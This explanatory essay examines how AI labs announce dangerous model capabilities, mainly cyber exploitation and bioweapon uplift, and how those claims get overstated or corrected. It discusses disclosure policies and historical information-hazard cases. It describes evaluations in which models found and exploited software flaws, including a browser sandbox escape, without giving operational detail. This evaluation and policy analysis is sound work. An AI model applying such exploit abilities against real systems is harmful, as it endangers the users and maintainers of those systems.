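# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities: what labs should say, and how they should correct it

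## What a dangerous-capability announcement claims

A dangerous-capability announcement is a public statement by an AI company that one of its models can or may be able to do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, publish these statements in blog posts, press briefings and system cards, which are long technical reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI together made at least six such announcements between May 2025 and September 2026.

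Anthropic made one such announcement on April 7, 2026, about a model named Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their systems before similarly capable models became common. It described three flaws that already had fixes and kept the details of nearly all the others secret.

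The core of such a post is a milestone claim, a public statement that an AI system has reached a new dangerous ability or crossed a stated risk threshold. In computer security, these claims depend on the difference between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone could abuse, and an exploit, which is a working method of abusing it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, but had not managed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans.

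The usual measure for biological and chemical weapons is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools already available. Labs choose which year's tools to use for this comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card uses those of 2023. A lab can therefore truthfully report uplift from a new model even if last year's model gives the same help. A fixed starting year is useful for tracking how far the danger has risen since then, but readers learn little from it about what changed with the new model.

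### Four claims that headlines merge

"The model can do X" may stand for any of these:

1. The model did X once, in a test.
2. The model does X reliably.
3. The model does X better than existing tools or models.
4. People will come to harm because the model does X.

Each claim needs its own evidence. In an invented case, a lab gives its model, Heron, a copy of the software that controls pumps at water plants, on an isolated machine with the password check switched off. Heron makes 200 attempts, and one yields a working exploit. The lab gives all these facts in its technical report. In its blog post, it writes "Heron can autonomously exploit industrial control software", which is true, since Heron did so once. A news site then reports that AI can now hack water plants, and another runs the headline "New AI puts drinking water at risk". Nobody has lied, but all these claims are based on the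 same test.

The first detail omitted was reliability, meaning how often an attempt succeeds. Even a low success rate can give a persistent attacker a good chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (199/200)^200, or about 63%. With 600 attempts, the figure is 95%. This kind of persistence is practical in software attacks, because a computer can run the attempts in parallel and check which one worked. It is impractical in work with a virus, where each failure may take weeks. The 63% figure is also very uncertain, because a single success in 200 attempts fits a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36 (a 95% confidence interval). Across that range, the attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 attempts runs from about 3% to over 99%.

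Real announcements have the same gap. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Both figures are accurate, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the lower one makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

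It is harder than it looks to establish that a model outperforms earlier models or existing tools. If a free scanner would also have found the hole Heron found in the pump software, the hole is still news, but it isn't evidence that Heron can do something new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch could not tell how far ahead it was at finding vulnerabilities, because spending on the search had probably risen sharply at the same time.

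A trial can show that a model helps people more than an older one did without showing that it will lead to harm, as an example from biology illustrates. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Some of the difference may come from the trials and not the models, because ten people with a still older model had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial that gave them four days instead of three. Nobody in any group produced a complete protocol. Anthropic added that even a perfect one would leave a significant gap between the document and its execution, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts too.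 A newspaper could fairly report that the model helped biologists write better protocols, but to predict casualties it would need evidence about who wants to use the model this way, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether they can do the laboratory work.

### Shown, and not ruled out

In several announcements since 2025, the lab has said only that it cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous capability. This is weaker than even the lowest of the four claims, because the lab has not shown that the model has the capability. Labs publish and act on such a weak finding because of their safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities would concern them and how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. The main component of these frameworks is the capability threshold, the level at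 which a capability would pose a severe risk and call for new protections.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

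When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for any model that the company had not yet found to be far enough below one. The lab therefore had to show that a model lacked a dangerous capability before it could go without the protections. The reason is that needless safeguards slow a model down and block some legitimate users, while missing safeguards on a model that can help make a weapon might lead to thousands of deaths. If the second mistake is a thousand times as bad as the first, safeguards are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous passes about 1 in 1,000. So when a lab activates safeguards, an outsider learns little more than that the lab puts the chance above some small number.

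A finding of "not ruled out" depends on the tests as well as the model. Once a model gets top marks on a test, that test can no longer show that the model falls short of a threshold. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold, and that the company was still working out whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections it was launching with. A lab with cruder tests could rule out less about the same model.

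Treating a model as dangerous before the evidence is definitive is a sound safety rule, but the uncertainty can get lost in news reports. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, but said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who "can't say for sure". Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), left out the uncertainty, although the article's first sentence used "might raise".

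A lab's chief executive can drop the qualifier too. In February 2026 OpenAI used nearly the same wording for the cybersecurity rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity."

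OpenAI announced both stages publicly for a later model, Astra. On August 7, 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the "cannot rule out" in its first sentence. On September 1, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, citing expert-led tests in which Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer.

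An overclaim is a claim stronger than its evidence supports, whether or not it later proves true. If OpenAI had called Astra Critical on August 7, that would have been an overclaim, even though the September tests confirmed it. A correction is a dated public change to an earlier claim, such as the September post, which raised OpenAI's earlier claim. Deflation occurs when a milestone claim is weakened after outsiders examine it, whether or not the lab publishes a correction.

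In its September post, OpenAI rated Astra's capability as Critical but judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. Axios reported this as a "critical" cybersecurity risk in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), which is a claim about harm rather than capability.

Anthropic changed its wording on the CB-1 threshold in smaller steps. A model meets this threshold, roughly, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" either way about Mythos Preview. It then wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having the ability, and later judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has it. Someone who reads only the last of these statements cannot tell how much the models improved and how much Anthropic became more certain.

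### Who reads an announcement

A lab writes one post, and at least six groups read it with different decisions to make.

| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders (people who write, run and repair software; health agencies) | What to fix first, and how fast | Which kinds of system are open to attack, whether tools they already have find the same flaws, and the exact flaw if it is in their own product |
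| Governments | Whether to test, restrict or prepare | The full evidence, in confidence; how sure the lab is; how soon others will have the ability |
| Rival labs | Whether their own models can do the same | How to test for the ability, and which safeguards held |
| Investors | What the lab is worth | Whether the lead over competitors is real, what the safeguards cost, and who checked |
| The public | Whether to worry, and what to ask of politicians | Which of the four claims the lab is making, and anything people can do themselves, such as installing updates |
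| Attackers | Which targets and methods are worth a try | Nothing. A recipe, the name of an unrepaired target, or word that an approach works would all help them |

A muddled comparison with existing models can delay defenders. Carlini and colleagues advised organizations without access to Mythos Preview to start at once with models already on the market, which had found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked. A security manager who took from the headlines only that Mythos was unprecedented might have waited for it.

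### Revealing too much and claiming too much

An announcement can fail by revealing too much. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as the code of a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw. An attention hazard is an information hazard in which publicity points attackers to an idea or target they might have overlooked. An announcement can create one without giving any technical detail. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in 2025 for not describing the weapon scenarios it worried about most, saying that the description might make attempts more likely.

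An announcement can also fail by claiming too much. Defenders then spend scarce time on the wrong problem, and fewer people are willing to act on the next warning, even if it is accurate.

The usual way to avoid overclaiming is to give details, but these are often the same details a lab would withhold to avoid revealing too much. A working exploit, for example, is the best proof that a flaw can be exploited, but it is also what would help an attacker most. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed, so the company withheld them. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this left some of their claims "difficult to verify".

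The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has tried to sort the details by audience. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and one for the few parties who must fix the problem. It also records a view among some experts that a lab should disclose more when it claims that a model cannot do something, and may publish little beyond an overall risk level when a model has crossed a threshold. The safety reasoning is good, but under such a rule labs would publish evidence for reassuring claims and little more than a rating for alarming ones, so the public would be least able to check the claims with the highest stakes. The tiers came out of discussions among the Forum's member firms, which stand to gain from a rule that lets them announce a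 rating and keep the evidence private.

The conflict is weaker for some details than for others. Readers can tell which of the four claims a lab is making if they know how many attempts the model made, how many failed, which defenses were on, what the testers compared it with and who graded the results. These facts give an attacker very little. The Forum puts study limitations and the human baseline in its public tier. In their main comparison, Carlini and colleagues reported 181 working exploits against the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, compared with two for the previous model. They add in a footnote that the test setup lacked the browser's process sandbox, which normally confines such an attack. The footnote doesn't help attackers, and without it a reader could think the model had found 181 ways to break into a complete, fully defended browser.

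## Four views on what a lab should say

Beyond these low-risk facts, a lab faces harder decisions about the working exploit, the list of unrepaired flaws and the test showing that a model can help with a virus, and about how soon to tell the public of the danger. People who write about these decisions tend toward one of four answers, though few hold any of them without qualification: publish everything, tell defenders first, tell governments and experts in private, or say nothing until outsiders have checked.

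### Publish the details

In computer security, full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw, including how to exploit it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*, defended the practice with an argument about incentives:

1. Attackers find flaws on their own, so secrecy protects users less than it seems to.
2. A flaw hurts a software company's customers more than the company, which therefore repairs it only under the pressure of bad publicity.
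3. A claim without details creates little pressure, because the company can call the flaw "theoretical".
4. Therefore, whoever finds a flaw should publish it in full.

By Schneier's account, researchers had already tried the alternatives. They first sent details of flaws privately to software companies, which ignored them or threatened legal action. Then they announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and the companies denied it until a hacker built an exploit. Companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published the full details.

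Details also let other people repeat a result, and a result that others have repeated is easier to believe. At a security conference in 2006, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch presented an attack that took over an Apple laptop in less than a minute, but the audience saw only a video of it. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, repeated an essayist's term for disclosing a flaw "without really disclosing it". Twenty years later, the security blog flyingpenguin made a similar complaint about Anthropic. *The Boy That Cried Mythos* asks why a company would announce thousands of flaws at all if it doesn't list them or give a false alarm rate.

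The incentive argument applies less well to AI labs than the argument about belief does. When a lab finds a flaw in someone else's software, full publication puts pressure on the developer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, rather than on the lab. In biology, publication cannot pressure anyone into a quick fix, because no company can patch the human immune system.

Full publication also arms attackers on the same day it informs everyone else. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reports that Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called it "information anarchy" that year. Schneier acknowledges this harm but thinks the benefits outweigh it most of the time. *"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) concedes more to Culp, arguing that companies act because of the threat of full disclosure and what it would do to their customers. If that is right,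 a researcher can give the company time to repair the flaw and still keep up the pressure. Schneier later called this a good idea too, as long as full publication remains the threat.

### Tell defenders first

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed delay. It is now normal procedure in software. An AI lab can also give defenders early access to the model that finds the flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The reasoning in its two posts that day comes to this:

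1. Until a repair is out, the details of a flaw help attackers more than they help the public.
2. Other developers will soon have equally capable models, so defenders need to start now.
3. A lab decides who may use its model, and can therefore give defenders a head start.
4. Once a flaw has a fix, the lab can publish the details and outsiders can check the claim.
5. Therefore, a lab should give defenders the model and the details first, warn the public in general terms, and publish the rest in stages.

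Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favor defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but think attackers might gain in the short term if labs are careless about releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who had no part in the project, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". At least one defender made good use of the time before a wider release. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

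Mozilla was on the list, however, and most organizations were not. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie, objects that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems "get defended first". Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to begin with the makers of the most widely used software, but they worried about everything else. Language models work best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the expertise that the model lacks, while the field's defenders have no access to it. If something goes wrong at a hospital, the harm falls on patients, who had no say in the choice.

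A head start also helps little if nobody uses it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (June 2026) complained that developers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details.

Part of the answer is that repairs take human labor. Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers check the most severe reports before sending them on, because many unchecked reports would have overwhelmed the software's maintainers. They also limited the secrecy by promising to publish the details of certain flaws within 135 days of reporting them. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. In October, it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. More people can now get access, but Anthropic still decides who does.

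### Report in private

Writers on information hazards start from cases where a repair is slow or impossible, as with a method for making a virus more dangerous. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, reviewed how biologists, security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous findings, and drew lessons for AI labs. Their review supplies most of the material for a case for near-silence:

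1. A lab can always publish later what it has withheld, but it can't take back what it has published.
2. Several labs may hold the same dangerous finding, and a single one of them can release it for all.
3. Publicity can do harm without any details, by drawing in competitors and pushing labs to hurry.
4. Governments and trusted experts can prepare defenses without a public announcement.
5. Therefore, a lab should report to them in private and tell the public little.

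Wasil and colleagues do not go that far. They recommend a review board and a risk questionnaire before publication, and private repositories that record when a lab made each finding. A lab could later use that record to prove it was first, so it would have less reason to rush to publish. They also acknowledge that secrecy shuts out researchers who might have spotted a flaw in the system or in the lab's reasoning.

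#### The unilateralist's curse

The danger that one lab will decide for all by publishing is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model the curse mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want the common good, but each has to estimate whether the step would serve it, and their estimates contain errors. The step happens as soon as one member thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for the group, even if the average estimate is sound and nobody is biased or selfish.

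Suppose ten labs each learn that their models can produce the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this and deciding to publish. The method stays secret only if all ten judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one lab publishes is about 65%. For N labs that each misjudge with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the labs instead agreed to publish only when at least six of the ten were in favor, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

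These figures assume that the labs err independently. Real labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they would make many of the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of a release would be 10% under either rule.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in such a position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Labs could pool their reasoning, hold a vote, or defer to an existing institution. But to pool its reasoning, a lab may have to reveal the finding. A lab can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by raising its own threshold for publishing. In one version of the model, a lab that knows of three others in the same position should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the estimation error. If the lab were alone, any estimate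 above zero would be enough.

The curse also works in reverse. If every lab has to agree before any of them may issue a warning, the most reluctant lab can block a useful one.

The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but a lab that gains customers from an announcement might make it even if it expected the public to lose, so the real odds could be worse than the formula implies. However, the curse is a reason for restraint only where publication would do net harm, which is plausible for a recipe. A general warning without a recipe may well do good, in which case it helps that many labs can give it.

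#### Objections to silence

An essay titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history favors people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It says that societies already punish dissent heavily and that a principle of conformity would add to the pressure. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" the principle would have done good in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that an imagined vote could include the outsiders whom the decision affects. The two sides are closer on weapon methods, because the essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular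 caution and doubts only that well-meaning loners are much of the problem there.

If labs stay silent, the public also has to rely on people it can't observe. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that a company could put a model capable of producing bioweapons on the market without the public or politicians knowing. The article agrees that biosecurity experts and officials must hear of such a capability immediately. But it quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework" and wants the public told closer to the time of discovery.

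Silence also doesn't always last. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of Mythos Preview about two weeks before the announcement, through a misconfigured publishing system. Defenders of private reporting can rightly argue that leaking a model's existence is far less harmful than leaking an exploit, but that is a reason to guard the details and gives a lab little reason to hide that the danger exists.

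### Wait for an outside check

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, advised readers to "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say about their own models until someone independent has verified it. If readers should ignore unchecked claims, labs might as well not make them:

1. A lab profits when people think its model is powerful, and a dangerous model sounds powerful.
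2. The lab chooses which results the public sees.
3. Exaggerated claims do harm even when the lab believes them.
4. Outsiders can test a claim before the lab announces it.
5. Therefore, a lab should make no public claim until they have.

There is good evidence that labs report results selectively. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a much-repeated story about GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI told the story in its system card without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Schneier and Lie called the published results for Mythos Preview a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier and Lie replied that this did not show how often the model raised false alarms in its unfiltered output, and that similar models which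 catch nearly every real bug also report convincing flaws in code that is already correct.

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that overestimating a technology makes the public more likely to end up with dangerous products and can narrow the directions research takes.

Outside checks take time, and the testers need access to the model. If rival models are a few months behind, a warning that waits for a full outside study may come too late for defenders to act on. Anthropic's April announcement suggests that the delay need not be long, because several partners had already been using Mythos Preview for weeks by then. Companies with free access to a model are not ideal judges of it, but a lab could give independent testers access during the same weeks.

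Outside checks can also go wrong. Newport's post relied partly on reports that small, cheap models had found the same flaws as Mythos Preview. A reader commented that the testers had given those models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, and that Newport had counted a single experiment twice. The technical dispute is long, but the comment exposes a gap in the rule, because an outsider's rebuttal needs checking as much as a lab's claim does. Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, which is less strict than asking for silence.

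### Danger as marketing

Some critics go further and suspect that the warnings are a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, calls the method "scare, hype, release". He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release in full. Several of the people behind that announcement later moved to Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and the company's valuation rose. Two months later it put a Mythos model on general sale with added guardrails.

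In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called the April announcement "very much a PR play" and blamed reporters for repeating the company's talking points. Newport quoted a commentator who compared Anthropic's launches to iPhone launches, except that "the product is existential dread".

The charge could be true even if no one is lying. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Harms Race Podcast*, chorrocks says the pattern needs only that a company loses nothing by expressing concern but loses a competitive advantage by acting on it. Companies would then express a lot of concern and do little about it, however sincere their staff are.

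The same critics take the underlying danger seriously. Schneier calls the announcement a PR play, but in the same post he says that the people panicking are "correct about the problem", even if nobody can predict the timing. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, felt "played", but also took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defenses needed work. They disagree with Anthropic about how large and immediate the threat was, and about who gets to vouch for it.

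Labs reply that silence would be worse. If similar capabilities were about to spread, as Anthropic predicted in April, a company that said nothing to avoid charges of hype would leave others to learn of the danger from the first attacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended public warnings again in August. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blamed the public's low opinion of AI on decades of distrust toward companies and governments. He wrote that honesty about risk was right on the merits and no worse for public trust than ignoring it. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports his answer to an earlier charge of "safety theater", which was that some of Anthropic's claims "just can be verified now", while others depend on the future. Fortune reported that he has also said the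 company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

A more concrete defense is that holding a model back costs money. A warning that costs a lab nothing is weak evidence on its own that the lab believes it, because a dishonest lab could issue it as easily as an honest one. Lost sales make the evidence stronger. The commentator Wiblin argued that Mythos could have pushed Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the company gave this up because of the risk. *Against Credulous AI Hype* answers that Wiblin never explained where the figure came from, and that Anthropic might have been building excitement for an unfinished model ahead of its stock market listing.

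The release two months later doesn't show which account is right. It made the sacrifice much smaller than Wiblin supposed, which supports Marcus's account. But Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, so an honest company would also have released the model later with safeguards. And a company about to sell shares would announce a real advance just as eagerly as an exaggerated one, so the profit motive is a good reason to ask for evidence but not to assume that the claim is false.

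### Where the facts would decide

Some of the disagreement is about values. For example, no measurement can settle who should choose which hospital's software gets repaired first. But much of the disagreement depends on five questions of fact.

| Question | What turns on the answer |
|---|---|
| Does an announcement help attackers? | If a general warning is enough to put them on to a new method, private reporting looks much better. If they gain only from the details, labs can warn the public and keep the recipe back. |
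| Can defenders use a head start? | Early access justifies the secrecy if repairs come out before attackers catch up. If flaws sit unrepaired for months, publishing everything at least puts pressure on whoever should fix them. |
| Do labs overstate? | Frequent exaggeration would favor waiting for an outside check. If labs are usually right, or too cautious, waiting mostly delays warnings that people need. |
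| Can outsiders check a claim without the details? | If they can, a lab can keep an exploit secret and still earn belief, and full disclosure loses one of its main arguments. |
| Do corrections arrive? | A lab can afford to speak early and uncertainly if people who saw the first claim also see the correction. Otherwise the first statement has to be right. |

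## Whether an announcement helps attackers

An attacker can learn from an announcement how to do something, that it can be done at all, or that it is worth trying. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls these dangers data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the specifics, and sometimes just the news that something works is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public, because a warning shortens an adversary's search through the many ways to do harm.

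A lab that withholds the data can still create the other two hazards. Outsiders needed only 63 days to reproduce quantum circuits that Google had announced but kept secret. Bostrom notes that concealment can also attract interest, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. A public quarrel over whether to publish something also reveals to attackers which approaches the experts fear most.

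How much an announcement helps attackers depends on what they lack. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a weapon to a puzzle. One piece is of little use to someone who is missing many others, and the most dangerous piece to publish is the one that is hardest to find. In biology that is often tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. The number and skill of the attackers matter too. A few experts would probably find an easy idea by themselves, so publishing it does little harm and may help defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may not think of even an easy idea, and publishing it can remove what was stopping them.

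### The al-Qaeda message of 1999

The most direct evidence of an attention hazard is a message of April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that one source of that attention may have been a television appearance in November 1997, in which the US secretary of defense held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington's population. Bostrom lists vividness as a separate hazard, because a striking image can move people when the same facts in dry prose would not.

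The evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's program is weaker than Lewis and colleagues' flat statement of it suggests. According to Harmouch (2026), al-Qaeda's leaders had long wanted weapons of mass destruction and saw getting them as an obligation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* dates the group's first known attempt to buy nuclear material to around the end of 1993. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought the group's interest followed the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, an attack that would have made the news without any official warning. The American warnings therefore did not create al-Qaeda's wish for such weapons, but they may have turned it toward biology, as an attention hazard would.

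The program achieved little. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist working for the group failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The next recruit had to abandon his laboratory when the US-led coalition invaded Afghanistan in 2001. The claim that such weapons were simple to make was false, at least for this group. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but the episode suggests that an exaggerated warning can attract attackers too. Such a warning may then waste the attackers' time, but no lab could count on that.

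Al-Qaeda lacked a competent specialist. In the same message, al-Zawahiri called looking for one the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" forward, and a general warning about germs did not supply one. An AI lab's announcement could come closer to doing so. If the lab states that a model on public sale gives novices expert help, such a group learns where to look for the expertise it lacks, though whether it gets that help depends on the model's safeguards. The same statement about a model that no outsider can use would help the group much less.

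### The bird flu papers

Al-Qaeda's leaders were reacting to general talk, whereas the dispute over H5N1 bird flu was mainly about data. The virus rarely spreads between people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. He called this "very bad news, indeed" and said the altered virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told the journal *Science* that it was probably among the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

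In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, unanimously recommended that journals remove key details from Fouchier's paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka.

Fouchier gave a milder account at a public meeting on February 29, 2012. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that the virus had spread to three of four ferrets in a neighboring cage, and that none of the animals that caught it through the air had died or become severely ill. Ferrets died when researchers put very high doses directly into their lungs. Eleven days earlier, ABC News had reported that airborne infection killed all 40 exposed animals. Fouchier blamed misperceptions and press accounts, but his new statement that the virus did not spread like seasonal flu contradicted his reported words in Malta. He did not respond when *Science*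 asked about the discrepancy. Seven board members told the journal that, on first impression, the clarifications had not changed their views.

A month later the board reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision. The majority gave several reasons:

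- The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term.
- New evidence suggested that knowledge of the mutations could improve the monitoring of wild viruses.
- Redaction could damage the international cooperation on which preparation for a pandemic depends.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that it was "immediately and directly enabling", because the altered viruses seemed to them as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted that existing monitoring could soon make much use of the data. Some outside experts had said the same in January, according to *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

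Both sides were predicting what attackers would do, partly on the basis of a classified briefing, so the votes are not evidence that publication helped anyone misuse the work. By the time the board first recommended redaction, Fouchier had already announced that the virus could become airborne in mammals, and experts had made clear how much this frightened them, so redaction could protect only the data. Even that protection might not have lasted. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier later said his group and Kawaoka's had found some of the same mutations. If two expert teams can separately reach overlapping results, a third probably can too. Secrecy would then delay skilled attackers and keep out mainly unskilled ones.

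Defenders, meanwhile, had no agreed way to get the withheld details. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was surprised to learn this, according to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012). In March, the majority and the dissenters both asked for a system to pass the details to scientists who needed them.

### The toxin that existing medicine could treat

No such system existed yet in October 2013, when a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum is the most poisonous substance known, and the team reported that available antitoxins did not neutralize the new type. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Scientific American reported that the journal agreed and planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin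 existed.

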